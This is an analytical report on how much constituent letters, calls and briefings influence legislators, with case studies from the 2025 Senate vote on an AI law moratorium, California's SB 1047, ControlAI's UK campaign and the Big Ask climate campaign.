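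Staff who log the mail have a lower opinion of it than chiefs of staff do. In the LegBranch survey, junior staff described much of it as misinformed, badly timed or irrelevant to what the member was working on, and the author concluded that it rarely influences policy. Junior staff know what the letters are like, but they know less than senior staff about what reaches the member.

### An experiment with imaginary letters

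The 2016 survey included an experiment on how staff judge letters. Each of the 101 staff imagined that the office had received letters about a bill before Congress. The researchers randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200), whether they supported or opposed the bill, and whether their wording was very similar or very different. They also varied whether the writers were constituents, members of a nonprofit citizens' group or employees of a large local company. Staff then rated the letters on three four-point scales.

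| Comparison | Likelihood of telling the member | Weight in advice to the member | How representative the letters seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rather than different wording | 0.49 lower | 0.46 lower | No clear difference |
| 20 letters rather than 2 | 0.92 higher | 0.55 higher | 0.46 higher |
| 200 letters rather than 20 | 0.44 higher (weak evidence) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

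Similar wording therefore cancelled most of the extra weight that staff gave to 20 letters over 2. If the effects add up, 20 form letters would carry about as much weight in an aide's advice as 2 differently worded letters. The experiment was too small to test that combination directly. The margins of error are also wide, and the true reduction from similar wording could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.77 points.

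Staff did not rate similarly worded letters as less representative of the district. This conflicts with the interviews, in which staff dismissed online campaigns as unrepresentative. One possible explanation is that staff think people who send form letters are as typical as other writers but care less about the issue.

Staff also judged letters by who sent them. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that 62 per cent of staff considered letters from a company's employees at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34 per cent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 per cent for those from members of a citizens' group. The groups of staff being compared were small, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. If the result holds for letters about AI, an AI company that gets its local employees to write could have an advantage over an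 advocacy group whose supporters mention their membership.

All the letters were hypothetical, and only 9.6 per cent of the staff invited took part. The researchers also told participants how similar the wording was, whereas staff in a real office would have to notice this themselves.

### What a form letter is worth

Some staff give form letters no weight. Interviewees told Henderson and colleagues that they paid little attention to prewritten emails. The House delivers mail from advocacy groups' online tools through a separate system, Communicating with Congress. Its designers wanted to help offices sort campaign mail, but the separate channel may also make that mail easier to disregard.

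Other evidence suggests that form letters have a little influence. Staff in the experiment gave them less weight, but larger numbers of letters still made staff more likely to tell the member. Form letters can also get an issue into a mail report that ranks issues by volume. And if an office includes them when it counts mail before a vote, each one counts as much as the nurse's email.

Form letters could also do harm. In 2011 the Congressional Management Foundation found that 53 per cent of staff believed most campaigns of identical messages were sent without the constituents' knowledge or approval. One chief of staff remembered replying to a constituent who denied having written and had apparently forgotten signing a form email. An office that suspects fraud may trust the organiser less when the organiser next asks for a meeting. Form letters may also reduce the value of other people's mail.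 Staff told LegBranch that electronic messages had become much less useful since low-effort advocacy tools arrived. Answering form letters also takes time. In the mid-2000s, 73 per cent of managers said their offices spent more time on constituent communications than two years earlier, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*.

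The evidence best fits the view that form-letter campaigns help a little. Nobody has shown that one made a member less likely to support its cause, but the experiment can't rule that out because it had no group that received no letters. The benefit probably comes mostly from the first few dozen letters, from which an office learns that some constituents have heard of the issue. After that, a campaign gains more from asking ten supporters to explain their views in their own words than from collecting another thousand form letters.

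### How staff recognise form letters

Staff can discount a form letter without judging whether the writer is sincere. They compare the text with other messages and check the address. In the House, they can also see whether the message came through the channel for advocacy campaigns. These checks work well on an open campaign, which has no reason to disguise its letters.

None of the checks confirms that the named person wrote the message or agreed to send it. Someone with a list of real residents and their addresses could pass the address check, and could pass the text check by wording each letter differently. Staff could still identify a reworded campaign if it came through the separate House channel, but a sender could avoid that channel by using the contact form on a member's website.

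Ward (2025) told the House subcommittee in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* that staff look for trends manually and only within their own office's data. The House's digital service, which Ward runs, has proposed a shared system that could support better tools, including AI that sorts mail. Without such a system, an office that receives fifty differently worded letters about an AI bill cannot easily learn that two hundred other offices received fifty similar ones the same morning.

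## Has constituent pressure changed AI laws?

The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is the AI measure that constituents can best claim to have defeated. Thousands of people called or emailed senators about it, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. But governors, attorneys general, children's groups and conservative broadcasters were pressing the same senators, and despite the final margin, the outcome depended on one or two votes. The calls probably helped, but nobody has published evidence that they were decisive. Later fights over AI laws provide little evidence that the side with more callers wins.

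### How the moratorium got into a budget bill

The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to Nguyen's Verge story *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025. House Republicans then wrote it into President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" of tax and spending cuts. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the clause, section 43201(c), on 14 May, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Consumer Reports warned that the clause would have stopped states from enforcing both existing and future AI laws. The House narrowly passed the bill on 22 May.

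Hardly anyone had noticed the clause. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* says that opposition "only really picked up" after the House vote. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote that she hadn't known the moratorium was in its 940 pages and would have voted no. She threatened to vote against the bill if the Senate returned it with the moratorium intact. House Republicans had a very small majority, so the threat was serious.

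Supporters had good reason to put the ban on state AI regulation in a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd Rule lets senators remove parts of a reconciliation bill that have little to do with federal spending or revenue. The ban had no obvious connection to either, so Cruz tied it to federal spending by denying grants for broadband and AI infrastructure to states that regulated AI.

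Axios wrote that this tie "backfired". The bill included $500 million in new grants, but opponents argued that its wording also put at risk $42 billion that Congress had already set aside to extend broadband. Governors with no particular interest in AI now had to consider how the bill might affect rural internet access.

### A deal that lasted a day

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most vocal Republican critic. She had long worked on children's online safety, and her state had passed the ELVIS Act, backed by the Nashville music industry, to stop AI tools from copying artists' voices without consent. On Sunday 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's safety and on people's likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, which cites Politico, she agreed partly because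 she thought it would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee.

The exemptions came with a condition that critics said would still stop states from enforcing a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). That night LawAI, a group that studies AI law, concluded in an analysis that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. On Monday advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders.

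Also on Monday, Mike Davis got involved. Davis is a lawyer with contacts in the Trump administration who runs the Article III Project, a conservative group. He asked Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, for the first hour of Bannon's show *War Room*, whose hosts regularly urge listeners to phone Republicans in Congress. The times below are from Nguyen's reconstruction.

| Time | What happened |
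|---|---|
| Monday, 8 am | Davis tells Bannon the compromise is worse than the original and asks for airtime |
| Later that morning | Davis finishes on air, and Bannon speaks to Blackburn by phone |
| 2 pm | A tech lobbyist hears that Blackburn will propose removing the moratorium |
| 6 pm | Bannon announces that she has abandoned the deal |
| 8 pm | Blackburn confirms it |
| 9 pm | She files an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to remove the moratorium |
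| Tuesday, after 4 am | The Senate passes the amendment 99 to 1 |

Supporters of the moratorium hoped that Trump would publicly endorse the compromise, which would have given nervous Republicans a reason to stay with Cruz. Davis says he urged people in the administration not to support it. A statement was rumoured for 1 am but never came. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had privately called the deal "a terrific agreement", but Cruz withdrew it and blamed "outside interests".

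### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. Once Blackburn had left the deal and the moratorium was clearly going to fail, a vote to keep it would have put a Republican on record for an unpopular measure and achieved nothing. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and he may not have been defending it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle.

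The margin was much narrower a few hours earlier. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats voted for the amendment, it needed four Republicans to pass. Nguyen counts three by Monday evening (Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul), which would have produced a tie. Susan Collins of Maine then became the fourth. Andrews instead says in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that four Republicans, including Blackburn, had vocally opposed the moratorium from the start. If all four had voted for the amendment, Blackburn's change of mind would have been enough to pass it without Collins.

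On either count, about 48 of the 52 Republican votes for the amendment came after the moratorium had effectively lost. Those votes don't show how the senators would have voted in a close contest, or that callers had persuaded them. Constituents could have changed the outcome only by influencing Blackburn, and perhaps Collins. Cruz had an interest in blaming one colleague, but the arithmetic supports his claim that his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn hadn't backed out.

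### How many people called or wrote

Davis told Nguyen that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators", the only published figure for the last day. Each person has two senators, so an average of three contacts means that some people must have contacted the same office more than once. Spread evenly across the Senate, the contacts would come to 90 per office. Members of Congress receive about 400 communications on an average day, based on the total Noveck gave a House subcommittee, so 90 more would be easy to miss in the mail. They would be more noticeable if most were phone calls or if Davis directed them to a few offices, but he gave no breakdown by state, hour or type of contact.

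Consumer Reports gave a larger figure but described it in two ways. On the day of the vote, it said that "nearly 80,000 individuals sent emails" in response to its petition against the moratorium. Later that month, in a statement on the White House's AI plans, it said that its members had sent "nearly 80,000 emails". If each supporter emailed two senators, 80,000 emails could have come from 40,000 people. Because the emails came from a petition, many were probably form letters, which congressional staff discount.

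Issue One, a group that works on political reform, said it had "mobilized more than 60,000 grassroots advocates". It didn't say what they did, so they may have called senators or only signed something.

Adding these figures would count some people more than once. A petition by Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen had more than 25,000 signatures on 4 June, according to Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025). By 17 June a wider coalition claimed more than 60,000 in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). Consumer Reports was one of the coordinators, so some of those 60,000 are probably also among its 80,000.

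Other campaigns published no totals. Fight for the Future's *Stop the AI regulation moratorium* offered a tool that phoned supporters and connected them to their legislators, much as the consulting firm had done in Michigan. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Urgent Americans call your senators and tell them you oppose*, urged people worried about AI risk to call every day and ask senators to invoke the Byrd Rule. The number of calls was therefore probably higher than Davis's figure, though nobody knows by how much.

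Since one or two senators decided the result, the national totals matter less than the numbers from Tennessee and Maine. If each campaign's supporters were spread across the country in proportion to population, about 60 of Davis's 3,000 callers lived in Tennessee and about 12 in Maine. Of Consumer Reports' 80,000 supporters, roughly 1,700 lived in Tennessee and 330 in Maine. *War Room* probably has more listeners per person in Tennessee than in Maine, so the real figures could be quite different. But Blackburn may well have heard from several dozen angry conservatives in one day, on top of many emails over the previous weeks.

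### Other explanations for the result

Republican governors gave senators a respectable reason to oppose the moratorium, which Trump favoured. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led a letter from 17 of them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the committee's Democrats, also lists 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, though Nguyen counts 37. A senator can ignore a form email much more easily than an objection from a governor of the same party and state. In early June the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservative Republicans, had also sent Senate Republicans a memo calling for the moratorium's removal, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*.

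But Blackburn agreed to the compromise on Sunday, after the governors had made their case and most of the emails had been sent, so the governors' opposition and those emails don't explain why she abandoned it on Monday. They do help explain why Cruz had so few votes to spare and had to negotiate with her.

Child safety and music explain more of Monday's reversal. Blackburn had accepted the deal because it seemed to protect the laws she cared about, but then learned that it might not. She had also just heard from bereaved parents, including Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In her floor speech, Blackburn praised states for protecting children and entertainers. Transformer gives much of the credit to LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation for finding the problem in the text and organising opposition to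 it. All this was skilled lobbying that would have been possible without phone calls from the public.

Bannon and Davis also have a strong claim to credit for the reversal. Republican staff and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible for it. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned on the same side, said that events had "basically" gone the way they described. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. None of these sources is neutral. Bannon and Davis wanted credit, and a senator has good reason to deny that a broadcaster told her what to do. In her statement on Monday evening, Blackburn said that the compromise could let Big Tech exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She was already concerned about kids and creators, but the mention of conservatives sounds more like Davis, who had complained about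 AI companies "cancelling" them.

Even if Bannon and Davis changed Blackburn's mind, their listeners' calls may have had little to do with it. Bannon spoke to her as soon as Davis went off air, before most of the day's calls could have arrived, and by 2 pm lobbyists were hearing that she would try to remove the moratorium. He says he told her that his audience loved her and would make as many calls and send as many texts as she needed. By his account, the listeners mattered because Blackburn could expect them to defend her against other Republicans. That is a form of constituent pressure, but it depended on someone who could speak to both the senator and the callers, which most letter-writing campaigns don't have.

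Finally, procedure made the moratorium easier to defeat. Senators could vote on it separately, because reconciliation bills allow unlimited amendments. The White House wanted the bill by 4 July, so party leaders had little time to repair the deal. If senators could only have accepted or rejected the larger bill as a whole, the moratorium might have survived the same opposition, as it did in the House.

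The organised public campaign and the letters from officials were connected. Advocacy groups including Encode, Common Sense and Americans for Responsible Innovation also arranged a letter from state legislators in all 50 states, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited pressure from a wide range of advocacy groups, according to The Markup, which lists opponents as different as the Teamsters union and the National Association of Evangelicals. These groups have members who vote, so their letters carry an implied threat of constituent pressure even if no member calls a legislator.

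The most likely explanation is that governors, advocacy groups and some public pressure left the moratorium with a bare majority, and Blackburn then withdrew because the compromise didn't protect what she wanted and influential conservatives offered to support her. Calls from the public may have made that decision easier, but it's hard to argue that they caused it.

Campaigners worried about catastrophic risks from AI have particular reason to be careful in drawing lessons from the vote. Transformer thought a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed, and Mowshowitz also thought concern about such risks had almost nothing to do with the result. Constituents who called about human extinction asked for the same vote as those who called about AI-generated abuse of children, but of those two issues, Blackburn had bargained only over the abuse of children.

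### Evidence that would settle the question

Records of calls to Senate offices, by hour and by the caller's position, would help most. Calls can't have been the main cause of Blackburn's change of mind if her office received few beforehand, but they might have been if it received hundreds on Monday morning. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can't demand these records. But Davis and Consumer Reports presumably have some data of their own, and even totals by state would help.

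Researchers could also compare senators using the private vote counts that party staff and lobbyists kept that Monday. If calls had an effect separate from that of governors, Republicans who got many calls should have turned against the moratorium earlier than those who got few, including in states whose governors stayed silent. The final vote can't be used for this comparison because all but one of the 53 Republicans voted the same way. A campaign could run a better test by randomly choosing which undecided senators its supporters call first, but with so few undecided senators, researchers would learn very little from one vote.

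### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, circulating new language to override state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They hoped to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, launched a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

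The opposition looked much like it had in the summer. More than 290 state legislators wrote to Congress, as did unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban on State* announced another letter, from state attorneys general. Governors Sanders and Ron DeSantis of Florida also objected, The Washington Stand reported. In the Senate, a letter released by Senator Markey's office urged Democrats to vote against the whole defence bill if it contained a moratorium. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, though he was still looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

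No campaign appears to have published a count of constituents' calls or emails in this fight. Some people surely called, since 5 Calls, a website that gives people scripts and phone numbers, published a script in *Protect State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). But the documented pressure came from officials and organisations, and preemption still failed, which slightly weakens the case that mass calls were essential in July. The comparison is imperfect because Republican leaders dropped the idea before any vote, and they had just seen the Senate reject something similar. If callers contributed to that earlier defeat, they also made this one easier.

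### Buying a list of supporters

Opponents of state AI laws have also organised constituents. Leading the Future set up a nonprofit called Build American AI in 2025 to promote federal regulation instead of state rules. By February 2026 the nonprofit claimed more than 500,000 supporters and said they were "calling congressional offices, signing petitions, and sending letters", according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). It gave no number for the calls or letters.

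Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* examined how Build American AI found its supporters. Using advertising data from Google and Meta, it estimated that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on adverts asking people for their contact details, or a little over a dollar a name. The adverts urged people to help America "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home. One said that "Congress must act now", which a reader could easily take as a call for stricter rules. But the group's template letter to legislators said "let's clear away unnecessary regulations".

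Most of the supporters appear to be real people, and nothing suggests that the group forged letters from them. It is less clear what they meant to support, since someone who entered an email address to help beat China may have no opinion on whether Congress should override New York's AI law. Brad Carson called the list "vaporware", though he helps run a rival political group whose only disclosed donor is Anthropic. Build American AI borrowed its method from the cryptocurrency industry. The exchange Coinbase created a group called Stand With Crypto, whose members wrote to Congress and visited the Capitol. According to Transformer, few of those members became effective organisers, but politicians found it harder to dismiss the industry's demands as the wishes of a few executives.

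The list had grown to nearly a million names by the time Leading the Future's leaders spoke to Punchbowl, a congressional news outlet, but it hasn't won preemption. In June 2026, after Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their draft Great American AI Act, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states wrote against it, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. More than 130 organisations did the same, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The draft's opponents also commissioned a poll in Trahan's district, and said in the Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* that two thirds of voters there would think twice about a candidate who supported removing state protections on chatbots. An opponent's poll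 about a hypothetical candidate is weak evidence of how people would vote, but Trahan could see from it how opponents might campaign against her.

Trahan's latest version of the bill leaves stronger state laws in place. The letters and the poll may have influenced her, but so may other events in those months. Neither side has published a count of constituents who contacted her or any other member about preemption in 2026. Technology companies had more direct access to the people writing the bills. A dozen congressional aides, including staff for leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force, took an industry-funded trip to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies, as Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*.

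The events of 2026 also cast some doubt on Transformer's guess that Congress would have overridden state laws on extreme risks if it had left other state laws alone. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, would override state laws on extreme risks and leave most others alone, and it hasn't passed. But Congress hasn't voted on it, and public concern about advanced AI had grown since 2025.

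Blackburn does not oppose preemption in general. Her own federal AI bill addresses it, and a supporter of the bill quoted in her office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* praised how it does so. That fits the view that in 2025 she objected mainly to the terms of Cruz's offer.

### Calls for a California bill that failed

California's SB 1047 is the clearest example of a failed campaign with a published count of its calls. The bill would have required companies to take precautions against catastrophic harm from AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it. According to the bill's sponsors, more than 4,000 supporters had phoned his office in September 2024 to ask him to sign it, and over 7,000 people had signed a petition. These figures are in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The sponsors also cited a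 poll in which 77 per cent of California voters supported the bill.

Even 4,000 calls is only about one for every 10,000 Californians, and the sponsors didn't say how many of the callers lived in the state. Newsom also heard from the bill's opponents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had launched a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Nobody has published the number of people who used it. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* describes a letter from more than 140 companies, organised by the startup investor Y Combinator. Trade groups asked him to veto the bill in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna,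 also wrote to Newsom about the bill, according to a later letter from House Science Committee Democrats.

The veto shows that a few thousand calls aren't enough to overcome this sort of opposition. The campaign might still have had an effect by making Newsom more willing to sign a weaker bill later. The post similarly told supporters to keep expressing disappointment because politicians would take it into account on future bills.

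Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year later. There seems to be no published count of constituents who asked him to, and a simpler explanation is that the bill had changed. SB 53 concentrates on transparency and was easier for companies to accept. Matsui noted in *Matsui letter opposing AI moratorium and proposed AI preemption executive order* (November 2025) that leading AI companies agreed with the law's approach. A governor needs less encouragement from voters to sign a bill when the industry is no longer united against it.

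### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's RAISE Act became law without any documented surge of constituent contact. Evidence of industry lobbying is easier to find. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Software and Information Industry Association urged legislators to withdraw the bill in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to amend it. Illinois then borrowed from both states' laws and added a requirement for independent audits (Fortune, 2026). No count of letters or calls seems to exist for Illinois either. Legislators there could copy much of what two large states had already adopted, and this may have influenced them more than constituent mail did.

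In Utah, Encode AI commissioned a poll showing support for an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. It then sent the results to voters in mass text messages to persuade them to press their legislators, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). The newspaper didn't report how many voters contacted their legislators. A Utah House member represents about 45,000 people, so a handful of calls might have mattered. But Fiefia abandoned the bill under pressure from the industry and the White House.

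He then ran for the state Senate and beat an incumbent whom Leading the Future supported. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that he now plans to revive the proposal, and that legislators increasingly think fighting the industry will help them win elections. His victory gave other Utah politicians better evidence of what voters would accept than text messages could. It may also make future letters more effective, since legislators who have seen a colleague lose have more reason to fear the people who write to them.

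### Data centres

Local opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, has changed politicians' behaviour more visibly than letters about AI safety have. By April 2026 President Trump and several governors were pressing data centres to buy or generate their own electricity to calm voters worried about their bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push to Make US Voters Love AI Gives Them New Cause to* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused new grid approvals pending an audit. In September the only AI measure Congress looked at all likely to pass before the midterms concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it relatively toothless.

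Not all of this counts as a success for constituent contact as the term is used here. Nobody has published a total of letters or calls to legislators about data centres, and opponents have other ways to be heard, including elections. They also have an advantage over people who write about AI safety, because a new data centre affects a particular place. Its neighbours can point to a site and an electricity bill, and the officials who decide on it often represent small areas.

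The industry evidently thinks organised support from residents is worth paying for. In August 2026 Build American AI, which had about $50 million available, announced a pro-data-centre campaign that would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The campaign's budget covers "grassroots engagement" as well as advertising, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), and the group plans to expand as state legislatures draft bills for their 2027 sessions.

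## How AI safety campaigns use letters and meetings

AI safety groups have won most of their named supporters in legislatures by meeting them. Constituents' letters have added only a few that anyone can identify. For years the field barely used letters at all. It worked mostly behind the scenes, through jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, and turned to public campaigning only in the past two years, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

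ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, has published the largest count of letters of any AI safety campaign. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported that more than 30,000 people had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers by January 2026. ControlAI later reported more than 195,000 messages.

The 150,000 messages came from 30,000 people, or about five each, so the total greatly overstates how many people took part. A supporter who writes twice to each of their two senators and their House member adds six messages. Even if all 30,000 people lived in the United States, there would be only about 70 in each House district. Most of the messages went to Americans. If all 150,000 had been spread evenly across Congress, each member would have received about 280, while an average office receives roughly 150,000 communications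 a year.

### Emails and briefings in Britain

The best comparison of letters with meetings comes from Britain, where ControlAI began approaching parliamentarians in December 2024 with no existing contacts. Its staff briefed them on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI, then asked them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026.

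lgonza and a co-author assessed this campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. They report that ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, and they credit those emails with roughly 5 to 10 of the signatures. Briefings did much better. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. So ControlAI gained one supporter for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, or for every two briefings, which makes one briefing worth somewhere between 500 and 1,000 emails.

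The emails may have been a reasonable use of time even though each one achieved very little. Around three staff worked on British parliamentarians for 16 months and held a little over 160 meetings, or about six working days of staff time per meeting. Each new parliamentary supporter took about two meetings, or about twelve days. ControlAI says its tool takes less than a minute to use, so 2,000 emails would take supporters at most 33 hours. This comparison leaves out what it took to recruit about 50,000 British subscribers, and the staff also spent time on debates and legislation.

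Many of the signatories also had no constituents to write to them, because about half of the 93 who sat at Westminster were members of the unelected House of Lords. The other 32 signatories sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. If the emails persuaded only MPs, they account for between a tenth and a fifth of the roughly 46 MPs who signed.

The estimate of 5 to 10 supporters deserves some caution because both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and had a chance to comment on the draft. The authors disclose all this, and they conclude that ControlAI should get more funding. They have more reason to exaggerate the campaign's overall success than the difference between its two methods, since ControlAI gets the credit for both. On its main website,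 *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI gives the letters more credit, saying that lawmakers support the campaign "in part" because of thousands of messages from the public, but it is also trying to persuade visitors to write.

Emails may also help to win meetings. If an MP agrees to a briefing because forty constituents have written about AI, and then signs, the signature is credited to the briefing. On the assessment's figures, a success rate of 48.5 per cent over 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, not 125, so dozens of politicians must have signed without a briefing or before it began. Some of them may have heard from constituents first, but ControlAI's staff were emailing the same people, so nobody can say how many signed because of constituents.

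The success rate for briefings has a similar problem, because politicians who accept a meeting about AI are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation. Even if ControlAI met every MP, it could not expect half of them to sign.

Unlike a letter, a meeting lets a lawmaker ask questions. García Martínez (2026), in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, describes a parliamentarian who interrupted her to ask what he or she could do about the problem. She has since raised practical next steps earlier in the conversation. MPs' staff had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians then signed one. A form email probably couldn't have overcome that objection, since the reader can't question it.

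### From a signature to a law

Signing ControlAI's statement is a public commitment, but a fairly mild one. The statement asks the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation", so a Labour MP can sign it without opposing the Labour government's stated policy. It doesn't say what the regulation should contain.

Some signatories have gone further. Two debates on superintelligence followed in the House of Lords. In March 2026, a group of MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, then introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. Such bills very rarely become law without government support, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers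 seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Ministers control most of what Parliament passes, and ControlAI has had little access to them. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings that ministers held with the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. A hundred backbench signatures may make it easier for a minister to act, but so far they haven't produced a law.

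### The Big Ask

The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a British climate law, is the strongest evidence that mass letters can help produce legislation. Unlike ControlAI, it relied mainly on messages from constituents. Friends of the Earth shut down many of its other campaigns to run it. The campaign launched in May 2005 and demanded that the law require emissions to fall every year. Supporters sent postcards asking their MP to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition, in favour of a climate bill.

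According to Carter and Childs, in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, around 200 postcards seemed to be enough to persuade an MP to sign. Local groups therefore spread their efforts across constituencies so that as many MPs as possible would get a large batch. By November 2006 about 130,000 people had contacted their MP, and 412 of the 646 MPs had signed. The government announced a climate bill that month. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, with only three MPs voting against it.

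The Big Ask produced about 200 messages per MP, while ControlAI's 10,000 emails come to about 15 per MP. If the campaigners' figure of 200 is even roughly right, hardly any MP can have received enough of ControlAI's emails for their poor results to show that mass letters fail on AI. Matching the Big Ask would take around 130,000 emails from different people.

But the figure of 200 was an impression, not an experimental result. More than 200 MPs signed in the first seven weeks, and many of them probably already agreed. Signing an early day motion also commits an MP to less than signing a statement about human extinction. And by 2005 most voters had heard of climate change, so a postcard reminded MPs of a familiar issue.

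Carter and Childs call the campaign only one factor in the law's success, though Childs helped to run it. The science had become stronger, and a government-commissioned report by the economist Nicholas Stern warned that climate change could badly damage the economy. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, wanted to change his party's image and took up the environment as a cause. Friends of the Earth had built relationships with people close to him. In September 2006 Cameron publicly backed a climate bill, and within six weeks the environment secretary, David Miliband, announced that the government would introduce one. Miliband had reportedly said in private that Labour couldn't be the only party against the idea.

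Postcards from constituents probably helped make the bill safe for all three parties to support. Cameron's endorsement then gave ministers an urgent reason to act. Friends of the Earth kept up the pressure afterwards and got a tougher target for 2050, but ministers refused to put annual targets, one of the group's central demands, into law. The campaign was also hard to copy in European countries that elect legislators from party lists, where voters have no single local member to write to.

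### Politicians who agree but don't act

PauseAI, a volunteer-based group that campaigns for an international pause in advanced AI development, thinks briefings will fail without something like the Big Ask behind them. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing, believes it, and does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a powerful industry and none of her voters has mentioned the subject. They argue that she lacks a visible group of constituents who care about AI and will remember her decision at the next election.

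They say they saw this happen at a conference they held in Brussels, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. One politician's remark is weak evidence, and asking for more public support can be a polite way to decline. The Big Ask is a better example. In December 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, urged environmental groups to mobilise the public so that the government would find it politically easier to act. Brown was a senior minister, and his government went on to make the decision he was advising them about.

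If PauseAI is right, ControlAI's figures can't show which method is better. A briefing might get a politician's signature, while constituents' letters determine whether the politician later does anything difficult. Nobody has tested this. Doing so would require following briefed politicians and comparing those who then heard from many constituents with those who heard from few.

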